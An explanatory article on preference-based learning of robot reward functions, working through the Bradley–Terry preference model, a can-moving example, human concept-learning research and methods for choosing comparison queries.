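# How human concept learning shapes preference-based learning of robot policies

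## What does a robot infer when a person prefers one behaviour to another?

In preference-based learning methods, a person watches two examples of a robot's behaviour and says which is better, and an algorithm estimates the robot's objective from many such answers. Developers of large language models use the same technique under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. It appeals to roboticists mostly because it is hard to write a formula for a well-wiped table or a well-scrambled egg, and hard to demonstrate the task by steering an arm with many joints. Picking the better of two attempts requires neither skill, but it does require some idea of how the robot behaves and what one wants from it. People often form both ideas while they are answering, in ways that psychologists study as concept learning, and the usual algorithms don't account for this.

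### The loop

A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose an action in each situation. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions recorded in one run of the policy, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. A reward function scores behaviour numerically and represents the robot's objective. It often scores every step, and the sum of these scores over a segment is the segment's partial return. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) allows a more general form, in which the score can depend on measured features of the whole trajectory and the unknowns are the weights on those features.

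Much later work follows a procedure that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A program takes pairs of segments from the current policy's trajectories and shows each pair to a person as two video clips, each lasting one to two seconds. The person picks one, marks the two as equally good, or declines to compare them. The program then adjusts a neural network, the reward model, so that its scores match all the answers so far as closely as possible. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy by trial and error to earn higher scores from the reward model, and the improved policy supplies the next clips.

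The contractors read one or two sentences about the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs, spending three to five seconds on each. This took between half an hour and five hours of human time per task, and the answers covered less than 1% of what the system did in training. The figures are old, but people still judge only a small share of the behaviour, and the reward model uses those judgements to score the rest. If the model generalises wrongly from the answers, the error affects all the behaviour it scores.

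### From an answer to a score

Between the answer and the score stands a preference model, the algorithm's assumed formula for how a person's reward function produces answers to comparison queries. The standard one is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

where R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two behaviours, usually their partial returns. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, two points 0.88, five points more than 0.99. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Statisticians know the formula as the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper of 1952, and Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

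The formula allows for mistakes, mostly when the two options are close in reward. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) make the amount of noise explicit with a coefficient β that multiplies the rewards. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. When β is very large, the person almost never picks the worse option, so each answer effectively rules out every reward function that scores the rejected option above the chosen one. They also derive the formula from the fairly modest assumption that, on average, people settle for an option within some margin of the best one; a wider margin means a lower β. Christiano and colleagues added a constant 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people occasionally slip even when the difference is obvious.

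The algorithm fits a reward function by maximum likelihood. For each candidate, the preference model gives the probability of every recorded answer if that candidate were the person's true reward function, and the product of those probabilities measures how well the candidate explains the whole set. The algorithm searches for the candidate with the highest product, which in code it does by minimising the cross-entropy. An answer of "equally good" counts half for each side, and Christiano and colleagues discard the pairs that people declined to compare. Robots that must learn from a few dozen answers often use a Bayesian version, which Bıyık sets out in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*. It starts with a prior belief over the weights and multiplies it by the probability of each answer, which gives a spread of plausible reward functions instead of a single one. Both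 versions depend on the preference model, and Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the fitting problem is not fully specified until someone has chosen one.

### Two routes for a can

Suppose a robot arm has to move a can across a table. Route A is 2 m long, and the arm knocks another can once. Route B is 3 m long, and the arm touches nothing. The person's reward is −1 per metre and −2 per knock, so route A scores −2 − 2 = −4 and route B scores −3. With B ahead by one point, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the person will choose it.

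Now suppose the person does not notice the knock. Their criteria (the properties of behaviour by which they judge it) and weights are unchanged, but route A now looks to them like 2 m with no knock, so it scores −2. The probability that they choose B drops to 0.27.

If the learner already has the penalty per metre, it only needs to estimate k, the penalty per knock. Route B scores k − 1 points more than route A, so the larger k is, the more often people should choose B. An answer of "A" is therefore evidence for a small k. When the learner compares k = 2 (the true value) with k = 0 (no penalty for knocks), each "A" multiplies the odds in favour of k = 0 by about 2.7, and each "B" divides them by the same factor. A person who never sees the knock will say "A" about 73 times in a hundred. After a hundred answers, the odds in favour of k = 0 are roughly 10²⁰ to 1.

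| What the person notices | Reward of A as the person sees it | Reward of B | Share of answers for B | Penalty per knock the learner arrives at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every knock | −4 | −3 | 73% | 2 |
| Half of the knocks | −4 or −2 | −3 | 50% | 1 |
| No knocks | −2 | −3 | 27% | 0 |

A policy trained on the bottom row always takes route A, which is worse by the person's own standards. More answers of the same kind only increase the learner's confidence in that choice.

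The noise in the model does not correct for this problem, because it represents random errors around the true reward. A person who missed the knock applied their criteria correctly to a scene that, as they saw it, had no knock. Assuming that the person makes more random errors can even make the inference worse. If β is set to 0.5 in the learner and the penalty per metre stays at 1, the value of k that best fits the bottom row is −1, a bonus for every can the arm hits. With β this low, the learner would otherwise predict a nearly even split between the routes, and the bonus accounts for how often the person chose "A".

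A real reward model has many thousands of parameters. Other queries would help to estimate the penalty for a knock, but only if the person saw the knocks in those queries.

### What the formula takes for granted

The missed knock violates the assumption that the person sees the differences that matter. Bıyık's thesis treats a trajectory's features as known, which is reasonable for the algorithm because it can compute them from the robot's records. But a person watching a short clip may not have noticed the same features, and the formula doesn't account for that.

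The formula also assumes that the person's criteria, here the −1 and the −2, are fixed before the first question and stay the same until the last. But a person might not consider knocks at all for fifty answers, then decide they are bad and apply the full penalty of 2 for the next fifty. The pooled answers would split about evenly between the routes, and the learner would estimate a penalty of 1, which the person never held.

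Another assumption is that the person understands what the robot could have done. This can matter even when both options are shown on the screen, because someone who believes the arm could easily have lifted the can over the obstacle may judge route A more harshly for the knock than someone who thinks it was unavoidable. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes more generally that the learner can misinterpret feedback if people have other, unstated options in mind when they give it.

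Last, the person has to judge by the assumed formula, which usually adds up the rewards inside each clip. People might instead judge by regret, which is how much worse the choices in a clip were than the best ones available. The same reward function would then produce different answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues warn that a preference model that describes people poorly could lead to a poorly learned reward function.

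### Formats of feedback

Comparison is one format among several. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, sort the signals that people give to robots into a few types, and with small changes of wording these are the ones that matter here:

- A comparison query shows a person two or more behaviours and asks which is better.
- A ranking puts several behaviours in order, from best to worst.
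- A rating gives a single behaviour a place on a scale, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good".
- Praise or criticism marks a single behaviour as good or bad; together with ratings given while the person watches, it makes up evaluative feedback.
- A correction changes what the robot did, for example by pushing the arm aside, and so points to a better action as well as finding fault with the old one.

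Algorithms treat ratings differently from comparisons and corrections. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), the reward model fits ratings directly as numbers, and fits comparisons and corrections as pairs with a winner and a loser. Methods described as preference-based do not always use comparisons. *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes "preference-based finetuning" of an arm that peels cucumbers, apples and potatoes, but nobody is asked to compare two peels. Instead, one expert labels the thickness of the peel at half-second intervals, using six categories, and then scores the whole stroke on a fixed scale.

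Each format has weaknesses. Baraka and colleagues give the example of a walking exoskeleton, whose wearer can hardly say which of two bad gaits is more comfortable. Praise is easier to give, but it can vary with the person's attention and depends heavily on what they think the robot could have done. Jeon and colleagues fit praise into the same formula as comparisons by treating it as a choice between the behaviour just seen and the behaviour the person expected. In the can example, suppose the arm takes route A, worth −4. A person who expected route B, worth −3, praises it with probability 0.27. A person with the same criteria who thinks the arm is clumsy, and expected two knocks on the short route (−6), praises it with probability 0.88. If an algorithm assumed the person expected route B when they actually expected the two knocks, it would conclude from all the praise that knocking into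 cans is desirable.

### Where comparisons are in use now

Roboticists use some of the comparisons they collect today only to rank finished policies. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators choose their own tasks and settings, run two policies without knowing which is which, and say which did better. More than 600 such trials were used to rank seven general-purpose policies. *RoboColosseum* (2026) also builds a global ranking from pairwise physical trials, and notes that RoboArena ran on a single type of robot. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) observes that the question is the same whether the answers are used to rank policies or to train a reward model, and that the judge is increasingly a learned or simulated stand-in for a person.

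Human preference labels over robot trajectories are scarce, so *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to generate comparisons from more than a million trajectories. An expert run ranks above a failed run at the same task, a run that matches the instruction ranks above one that belongs to a different instruction, and a video played forwards ranks above the same video partly rewound. The resulting reward model improved robot learning in several applications, but its rules concern progress on the task. Routes A and B both deliver the can, so these rules give no reason to prefer either.

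Researchers still ask people to judge how a robot should do a task. *CHOP* (2026) collects people's choices between alternative paths to adapt navigation policies. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) derives comparisons from the moments when people intervene, then uses them to steer a robot arm's policy without retraining it. Bıyık's group has used both comparisons and ratings to find comfortable gaits for exoskeleton wearers.

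*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the can example. It starts from the premise that "which is better overall?" has no clear answer when one run is faster and the other safer. In its toast-plating task, one run might use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while the other uses the spatula but drops the toast. The researchers let annotators name their own criteria and choose the better run on each. For 295 pairs of toast trajectories, the annotators made more than 1,477 judgements under 41 labels.

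On four real tasks, the policies trained this way beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 runs per method on each task. The results in simulation were more mixed. When Torne and colleagues gave the single-question method as many judgements as their own, the two methods' success rates at rearranging objects (0.79 and 0.84) were within the margin of error. The gap was wide on a task that required placing a nut quickly on the right-hand peg, when the demonstrations were fast only on the left-hand peg. A single judgement on that task has to combine speed with placement, just as a single judgement of the two routes has to combine distance with knocks.

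## How do people form a concept of how a robot behaves?

Someone who has watched a robot arm for a few minutes can usually guess what it will do next. They base the guess on a conceptual model, which is their understanding of how the robot behaves. People form these models by watching, sometimes without noticing, and some of the models are poor. In *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* (2022), Booth, Sharma and colleagues pointed out that roboticists had not consulted the psychology of how such models form, and proposed using two theories from research on teaching. Analogical Transfer Theory describes how people use a familiar case to understand an unfamiliar one. Variation Theory describes which differences between examples people must see to tell what matters in them.

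### Borrowing from a familiar case

Psychologists call the familiar case the base and the unfamiliar one the target. Booth and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that looks like a car but has omnidirectional wheels, so it can slide sideways without turning. For a pedestrian who meets one for the first time, the car is the base and the robot is the target.

The first step is retrieval. The pedestrian recalls a base for the analogy, here a car, because the robot has a car's body. In the second step, structural alignment, they match the parts of the two: front to front, wheels to wheels, and the way the wheels point to the way the vehicle goes. They can then infer something about the robot that they have never seen. A car has to turn before it can move sideways, so they infer that the robot does too and that it should be safe to stand right beside it. The last step is evaluation,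 checking the inference. If the robot slides sideways towards them, they have to repair the analogy or look for another.

The pedestrian reasoned well, but from the wrong base. *How to Understand Your Robot*, a 2021 workshop paper by Booth, Sharma and colleagues, warns that people easily form analogies between things that do not correspond, and end up with inaccurate models. The mistake can be large because people tend to carry over whole systems of connected relations, such as causes and their effects, rather than isolated facts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this the systematicity bias. A pedestrian who thinks of a car is therefore likely to assume everything about the robot's movement that would follow from steering.

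Alignment also makes the structure that two examples share easier to notice, and people may keep that structure as a general schema, especially if someone names it. Differences stand out too. If someone draws both routes for the can on one picture of the table, the knock lies where the routes diverge, and a viewer is much less likely to miss it. Sometimes the base and the target match only at a more abstract level, and a designer can help people see the match. In 2011 work that the review discusses, Takayama, Dooley and Ju noticed that a robot caught people off guard when it stopped to plan and then suddenly moved. They borrowed gestures of anticipation and reaction from animated films so that the pause looked like a character thinking.

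An interface could therefore help people in two places, by suggesting a good base and by laying out examples so that their parts correspond.

### How much comparison helps

People most often fail at the retrieval step. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, had people read a story about a military problem and its solution, then gave them the medical problem of how to destroy a tumour with rays without destroying the healthy tissue around it. The solution to both problems is to divide the force and have the parts converge on the target from different directions. People tended to find the medical solution if the experimenters hinted that the story would help. Without a hint, only about 20% of participants in these and later experiments used the story.

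Even 20% may be too high an estimate for everyday life. The problem came right after the story in the same session, which gave people a reason to suspect that the two were related. Spencer and Weisberg (1986) found no evidence of transfer to the same medical problem when a delay or a change of context separated it from the story. Someone who has seen a similar robot at work may well not think of it when a new one arrives.

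Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, looked for ways to help people apply a story's solution to a new problem. Asking people to summarise a single story, stating its underlying principle in words, or adding a diagram made little difference. Giving them two stories worked better. Gick and Holyoak asked people to write down what the two stories had in common, and sorted the descriptions into three levels by how much of the converging solution they captured. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that people with better descriptions were more likely to solve the new problem, both with the hint and without it. This is a correlation, and people who write good descriptions may be better at such problems anyway. Here too, the test came immediately after the stories.

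Better evidence that comparison itself is responsible comes from experiments in which everyone gets the same cases and only some people compare them. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, ran three studies with people who were new to negotiation:

- In the first, people who learned by comparing cases did better than people who had studied no cases.
- In the second, people who compared two cases had a marked advantage over people who studied the same two separately.
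- In the third, people who received more support in comparing the cases were more likely to use the strategy in a live, face-to-face negotiation.

Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (2003), in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, found the same advantage for teams. Teams that analysed the two cases separately did no better than untrained teams, so seeing two good examples was not enough.

*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) pooled experiments on learning by comparing cases and found an average benefit of 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner who compared cases did better than about 69% of those who did not. Of the 15 conditions examined, four were reliably associated with greater learning: learners were asked to find similarities, they were given the principle after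 the comparison, the material was perceptual, and the test followed immediately.

Comparison queries in robotics meet some of these conditions. Clips of a robot are perceptual material, and the person answers straight away. But a person can choose the better clip without working out what the two have in common. They may choose based on one striking detail and learn little about the policy behind either clip. None of the experiments above involved robots, so we can only guess how large the benefit would be for someone who labels robot clips. How long it would last is even less certain, because learners did better when the test was immediate.

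### Four steps with one robot arm

Variation Theory holds that people cannot notice an aspect of something until they have seen it vary. An aspect is a property that can take different values, as colour can be red or green. Variation theorists call these values "features", a word that roboticists use for the aspects themselves. Someone who has only seen one robot arm, which knocks into cans, has no reason to think of the knocking as something that could vary. An aspect is critical if a person cannot understand the concept without noticing it.

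Booth and colleagues draw a sequence of four steps from the theory, to be repeated for each aspect a person needs to learn. In the earlier example, the arm can move a can straight across the table (2 m, one knock) or go round (3 m, no knock). The aspect to learn here is how heavily the policy penalises a knock, measured in metres of extra travel.

1. **Repetition.** Everything stays the same. The policy counts a knock as nothing, and the arm moves the can across the same table several times. It takes the short route each time and hits the other can each time, so the person learns that the first knock was not an accident.
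2. **Contrast.** Only the aspect in focus changes. On the same table, with the cans in the same places, the arm now runs a policy that counts a knock as 2 m of travel, and it goes round. Since nothing else is different, the person can attribute the detour to the policy.
3. **Generalisation.** The aspect in focus stays fixed and everything else changes. A knock still counts as 2 m, but the person sees new tables. Where the detour adds 1 m, the arm goes round. Where it adds 3 m, the arm drives straight through and hits the can. After a few tables, the person can predict that this arm will go up to two metres out of its way to avoid a knock.
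4. **Fusion.** Everything varies at once, including the policy, the layout, the objects and the speed, much as it would in ordinary use. The person now has to tell from the arm's behaviour what kind of policy it is running.

Suppose instead that the person starts with fusion. They see one clip of an arm going around a can and another of an arm hitting a can on a different table. From two clips, they can't tell whether the second arm was running a different policy, failed to detect the can, or hit it because the detour was too long to be worth taking.

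The sequence takes time, and a robot with five important aspects would need five of them.

### Does the order matter?

The evidence that variety helps is reasonable. Booth and colleagues describe an experiment by Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994) in which students practised geometry problems. Students given highly varied problems needed less mental effort and did better on new problems than students given similar ones. In a second experiment, Quilici and Mayer (1996) gave students one or three worked examples of each type of statistics problem, and either varied the superficial details or kept them constant. Students did best with three examples that had different cover stories but the same underlying structure. Those with the least mathematical background gained the most, which is encouraging if the learner has no experience with robots.

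Both experiments changed how much the examples varied, but as Booth and colleagues describe them, neither compared different orders of steps. The review also lists lessons built on Variation Theory in subjects from Chinese characters to chemistry, but we cannot tell from a lesson's success which part of its design was responsible.

The workshop paper makes a more cautious claim about the order than the review does. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that teachers who apply the theory often ignore the strict sequence and that people still learn, though perhaps less effectively. They credit this point to a book by Ference Marton, the theory's best-known advocate. Their explanation is that a learner who can already pick out an aspect may go straight to generalisation. Someone who already knows that an arm moves its shoulder before its wrist, for instance, can learn from watching it reach for different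 targets. On this account, contrast has to come first only for aspects that the person cannot yet pick out. That is more plausible than a fixed order for everyone, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if people learn well from the wrong order, a defender can always reply that they must already have been able to pick out the aspect.

Psychologists have tested the order of examples much more thoroughly in research on how people learn categories. The two usual arrangements are blocked training, where learners see all the examples of one category before starting the next, and interleaved training, where examples from different categories are mixed (Kang, 2023). Most of the evidence favours interleaving, though with notable exceptions. In *Similarity matters*, Brunmair and Richter (2019) combined 59 studies and found a moderate advantage for interleaving of 0.42 standard deviations.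 Interleaving did best with paintings and other visual material, while blocking did better with words.

For robots, the categories are policies. A blocked programme would show a careful arm at four tables and then a careless arm at four tables, which in Variation Theory is generalisation without prior contrast. An interleaved programme would switch between the two arms while the tables also changed, which is close to fusion. Under the theory, teaching would begin with neither. Yet people tend to learn more from interleaving, and a likely reason is that it puts members of different categories next to each other, which makes the differences easier to see. This explanation agrees with the theory's emphasis on contrast, but the benefit of interleaving fits poorly with the idea that fusion must come last.

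Research on interleaving applies only loosely to robots. Most of the laboratory work asks learners to sort new still images, such as paintings or made-up shapes, into categories, whereas a robot's behaviour unfolds over time and the person has to predict it. The best order of examples also seems to depend on how similar the categories are and whether people can describe the difference between them. People can't be relied on to choose the best order themselves, since learners generally prefer blocking even when interleaving would help them tell similar categories apart.

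The support is strong for comparison, fairly good for varied examples, and weak for the four-step order. In a simple, direct test of the order, two groups would watch the same clips of the arm, one in the four-step order and the other in a shuffled order, and then predict the arm's route on a new table.

### What the 2022 review found in existing systems

Booth and colleagues used the two theories to re-examine 35 papers on how people and robots teach each other. They chose papers that aimed to summarise a policy for a person, change a person's beliefs about a robot, or teach a robot through feedback, preferences or corrections. They left out papers on robots that tutor people. They favoured highly relevant or influential work, for example papers with at least 50 citations, and most of the papers came from leading conferences such as HRI, NeurIPS and AAAI. Because they selected prominent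 work, the proportions in their sample are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

For each paper, they asked what the person got to see, what changed from one example to the next and what stayed the same. From this they judged which parts of the two theories the design had used, usually without its designers knowing. Six of the papers were about learning from preferences. All six used variation, since a person cannot choose between two identical options, and the review divides them by where the variation came from:

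- Four systems, by Sadigh and colleagues, Bıyık and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and Wilson and colleagues, showed people trajectories from different policies that began in the same situation. Jain and colleagues fixed the end point as well. The review classes these as contrast.
- The other two, by Christiano and colleagues and by Ibarz and colleagues, showed clips from a single policy running in slightly different environments. The review classes these as generalisation, and complains in passing that such clips are hard to compare because they start and end in different states.

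These labels depend on the aspect being considered. Different policies produce the two routes for the can on the same table, so the routes count as contrast if the aspect is the policy. If the aspect is knocking, they are a poor contrast because they also differ in length by a metre. A person might prefer route B because of the knock or in spite of the distance. To isolate the knock, the robot would have to show two routes of equal length, only one with a knock. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that Variation Theory leaves the designer to choose the aspects, which takes a good deal of experimentation and prototyping.

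Which category applies also depends on how long a person watches. In Christiano and colleagues' study, comparing a single pair of clips is generalisation. But the policy kept improving, so a person who labelled clips for several hours saw both the policy and the situations change. That is closer to fusion, the review's term for systems that update the policy live while a person gives praise or criticism.

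None of the 35 papers in the review followed the whole sequence of repetition, contrast, generalisation and fusion. The 2021 workshop paper reports the same for a set of 40 papers. Only three of the reviewed systems accounted for which familiar case people might use to understand the robot. The papers on teaching mostly treated the person as an oracle who can assess any behaviour perfectly at any time.

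Booth and colleagues reviewed existing designs. They tested no participants, and they did not build a system that follows the sequence to compare with one that does not. None of the 35 papers they reviewed used the sequence, which is unsurprising if the designers had never heard of the theory. This cannot show that people learned less, or that robots learned worse objectives, as a result.

A few results in the reviewed papers are consistent with this. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) made video summaries of what an artificial agent could do and struggled to find the right amount of variety. Too much confused viewers about the agent's abilities, and too little led them to overestimate or underestimate its competence. The review suggests that a more structured sequence might help, though Sequeira and Gervasio did not test one. In a study by Alexandrova and colleagues (2014), people corrected a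 robot's actions in a graphical interface, and seeing the actions displayed and being able to watch them repeatedly helped their teaching most. The review treats this as evidence for repetition, but the display may have been just as important.

### Correcting one feature at a time

The closest thing in the review to an experimental result for Variation Theory concerns people who push a robot arm to correct it. Bajcsy, Losey and their co-workers published the result in 2018, and *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account.

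People cannot push a robot arm with seven joints very precisely. Someone who wants the robot to carry a cup closer to the table pushes the arm down, and the cup tilts as well. A robot that treats every effect of the push as intentional will infer that the person wants the cup lower and tilted. The person then has to push again to undo the tilt.

The robot's reward function in the experiment had a weight for each of three features: the length of the path, the height above the table and the angle of the cup. After a push, the all-at-once method adjusts every weight according to how much the push changed its feature. The one-at-a-time method adjusts only the weight of the feature that changed most. If a push lowers the cup a lot and tilts it a little, the robot adjusts only the weight for height. But if an accidental change is larger than the intended one, the robot adjusts the wrong weight.

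Twelve people used both methods on two tasks. Eleven had technical backgrounds, and none had worked with this robot before. The robot started with incorrect assumptions about both the height and the angle in the harder task, but only about the height in the easier one.

| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and correct weights | No significant difference | One at a time better |
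| Final error in the cup's angle | One at a time better | One at a time better |
| Final error in the height | All at once better | One at a time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one at a time | Fewer with one at a time |

People also felt that the one-at-a-time robot updated its objective more correctly and left them with less to undo. However, they spent about as much time and force on both methods and rated their own success at teaching similarly. The advantage in the harder task is clear, but it was measured with a dozen people and a robot with three features, which Losey and colleagues chose because they were easy to understand.

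The one-at-a-time method restricts only the robot's update. Losey and colleagues deliberately gave people no instructions to correct one thing at a time, and people's pushes still changed several features at once. The method improved the robot's estimate of an objective that the researchers had chosen in advance. Booth and colleagues class the method as contrast, but the experiment does not show, as they conclude, that people are better at correcting a robot when they vary one feature at a time.

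The experiment also could not have shown much about what people learned. To minimize learning during the task, the researchers showed each participant the robot's initial path and the path to aim for, and explained which aspects of the task the robot tracked and how the current method learned from a push. Participants therefore did not have to work out how the robot behaved or what they wanted from it, and the researchers did not ask them afterwards to predict what it would do. Booth and colleagues say only that Variation Theory suggests a benefit for the person's learning.

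Another experiment in the same paper gives slightly more direct evidence about people's conceptual models. Ten people corrected an arm that learned from their pushes and one that returned to its planned path. Each task had a single feature to correct, so the experiment cannot separate the two update methods. People said that the learning arm understood them much better, but they did not find it easier to anticipate, with average ratings of 4.7 out of 7 for the learning arm and 4.9 for the other. People improved slightly on a second attempt at a task with the arm that did not learn, but not with the learning arm, which Losey and colleagues suggest may mean that the simpler arm was easier to get used to. One participant thought that a hard enough push made the learning arm "fall into another mode". The arm had only one mode, in which each push adjusted a weight in its objective and the arm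 replanned its path to match.

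## Which comparisons can people answer?

The arm in the last experiment had to learn from whatever pushes people gave it, but a robot that learns from comparisons can choose its own questions. It should choose them carefully, because the answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information. Most selection methods score each candidate pair by how much its answer should teach the robot, then show the person the highest-scoring pair, but that pair may be one that nobody can compare.

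*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. The robot starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 m/s as equally likely to be the person's favourite. To cut the possibilities in half, it asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 m/s would be better. A person with perfect judgement would give an answer that rules out every speed on one side of 5 m/s, but the two reaches look the same to a real person, who has to guess.

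A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 m/s divides the range at 5 m/s, just as a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 does. Suppose the person's favourite speed is 7 m/s, and a reach loses one point for every m/s it is above or below that. The standard preference model then predicts that they will choose 7.5 over 2.5 about 98% of the time, but 5.1 over 4.9 only 55% of the time. A selection method should favour the first question, but the criterion used by one of the most popular methods does not.

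### Volume removal

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), the robot chooses questions by volume removal. It gives each candidate reward function a weight for how likely that candidate is to be correct, and the weights add up to 1. After each answer, the robot multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of that answer if the candidate were correct. The total then falls below 1, and the size of the drop is the volume removed. The robot asks the question with the largest expected drop, and after the answer it rescales the weights to add up to 1 again.

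Take two candidates, F and G, each with a share of 0.5, and two possible questions. The first shows the person the same trajectory twice. The second shows a pair on which F and G make opposite predictions. Suppose the person answers "the first one":

| | Identical trajectories | A pair that separates F and G |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this answer if F is true | 50% | 90% |
| Probability of this answer if G is true | 50% | 10% |
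| Shares of F and G before rescaling | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.45 and 0.05 |
| Volume removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shares of F and G after rescaling | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Expected information | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

The answer "the second one" gives the mirror image. Both questions remove half the volume, so the rule gives them the same score, even though the robot learns nothing from the first question and a lot from the second.

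Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. For two options, no question can score higher than 0.5, and a pair of identical trajectories always reaches that score. The score is highest whenever the robot considers both answers equally likely, whether because the candidates disagree or because the person would be choosing at random.

Volume removal nevertheless works fairly well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search for the best pair tends to get stuck at a local optimum, which may be more informative than the useless global one. In a simulated driving task, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method converged faster than methods that did not actively choose or generate their questions. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people each answered 150 questions that a version of volume removal had selected in batches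 of ten. About 70 answers were enough for the simulated car to drive safely and sensibly. However, these people wanted much the same thing from the car, so the test was not very demanding.

The mathematical guarantee for volume removal is also weaker than it sounds. The robot picks one question at a time without planning ahead, and Sadigh and colleagues proved that the volume it removes falls only a limited amount short of what the best possible sequence would remove. But Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, point out that the guarantee concerns volume before rescaling, so it does little to show how well the robot learns. As the table shows, an answer can remove half the volume and leave the belief unchanged.

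### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing questions by information gain instead. The score is a difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's expected uncertainty about the answer

Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 prediction has 0.47, and a certain one has 0. To get the second term, the robot assumes each candidate reward function in turn is the person's true one, calculates the entropy of their predicted answer, and averages the results.

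The identical trajectories now have a gain of 0, the lowest possible score, because the robot cannot predict the answer (1 bit) and a person who held either F or G would still choose at random (1 bit). For the other pair, the robot is just as unsure (1 bit), but a person who held either F or G would answer fairly consistently (0.47 bits), so the gain is 0.53 bits.

The 2022 review by Booth and colleagues misstates this rule. It says the method maximises the robot's uncertainty and the person's, whereas both papers subtract the person's. A robot built to the review's description would seek out the questions that people can't answer.

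In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed that information gain, too, came with a guarantee when questions are chosen one at a time. In their 2021 article, they wrote that it has no such guarantee because it lacks adaptive submodularity, a mathematical property the guarantee requires. The case for using information gain therefore depends on the experiments.

The rule also has a limitation that matters more for people. It takes the person's uncertainty from the preference model, which assumes that people hesitate only when two rewards are close. If a knock lowers the reward by five points, the model predicts a 98% chance that the person will choose a clean route over one that is a metre shorter but includes a knock. But if the knock happens behind the gripper, where the person can't see it, they will probably choose the shorter route. Information gain avoids pairs that are close in reward, but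 it can still select pairs that look alike to the person when their rewards differ.

Some of the information may also be useless. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) notes that differences in the parameters of reward functions correlate poorly with differences in the behaviour they produce. For example, if avoiding a knock always requires a detour of at least one metre, a robot that counts a knock as 0.2 m of travel takes the same routes as one that counts it as 0.6 m. Asking questions to distinguish these two values takes up the person's time without improving the robot's behaviour.

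### Ease and learning in the 2021 studies

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules with real people on three tasks. Fifteen people judged a simulated car on a highway and a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets. Twelve people judged a real Fetch robot, whose arm had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. For each task, each person answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain. The questions came in random order, and participants did not know which rule had chosen each one. They had to pick one of the two trajectories every time.

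After each question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs on the driving task (p < 0.05) and the tossing task (p < 0.005), but the difference was not significant on the real robot.

To test the effect on learning, the researchers optimised a trajectory for each of the two reward functions learned from each person's answers, but only for driving and tossing. Participants preferred the trajectory from information gain on both tasks (p < 0.05). This is more direct evidence than the ease ratings, but it comes from 15 people and a single comparison per task. The study could not count wrong answers because a real person's true weights are unknown. In simulations, where the true weights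 are known, information gain produced fewer wrong answers, especially among the early questions, and the robot learned faster. However, the simulated users answered according to the same preference model that information gain relies on, which makes them close to ideal for it.

Before the first question in the study, the researchers described the task's features in plain language and asked each participant to rank them, to encourage consistent answers. Someone who has just ranked speed, lane position and distance to other cars knows what to look for in a clip. In another study in the same article, 15 people trained the Fetch robot with one demonstration and 15 volume-removal questions. One of them commented, "It was tricky to understand/infer what the preferences were".

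### The "about equal" answer

People who can't choose could be allowed to say so. Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" answer to the preference model, with a parameter δ for the smallest difference in reward that a person can perceive. The probability of choosing A becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

and likewise for B, while "about equal" takes up the rest. Setting δ to 0 gives back the standard formula. Bıyık and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments.

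In the can example, the standard model predicts 73% for the clean route B and 27% for route A. With δ = 1, the predictions become 50% for B, 12% for A and 38% for "about equal". The "about equal" option removes more than half of the wrong answers, but also some of the right ones.

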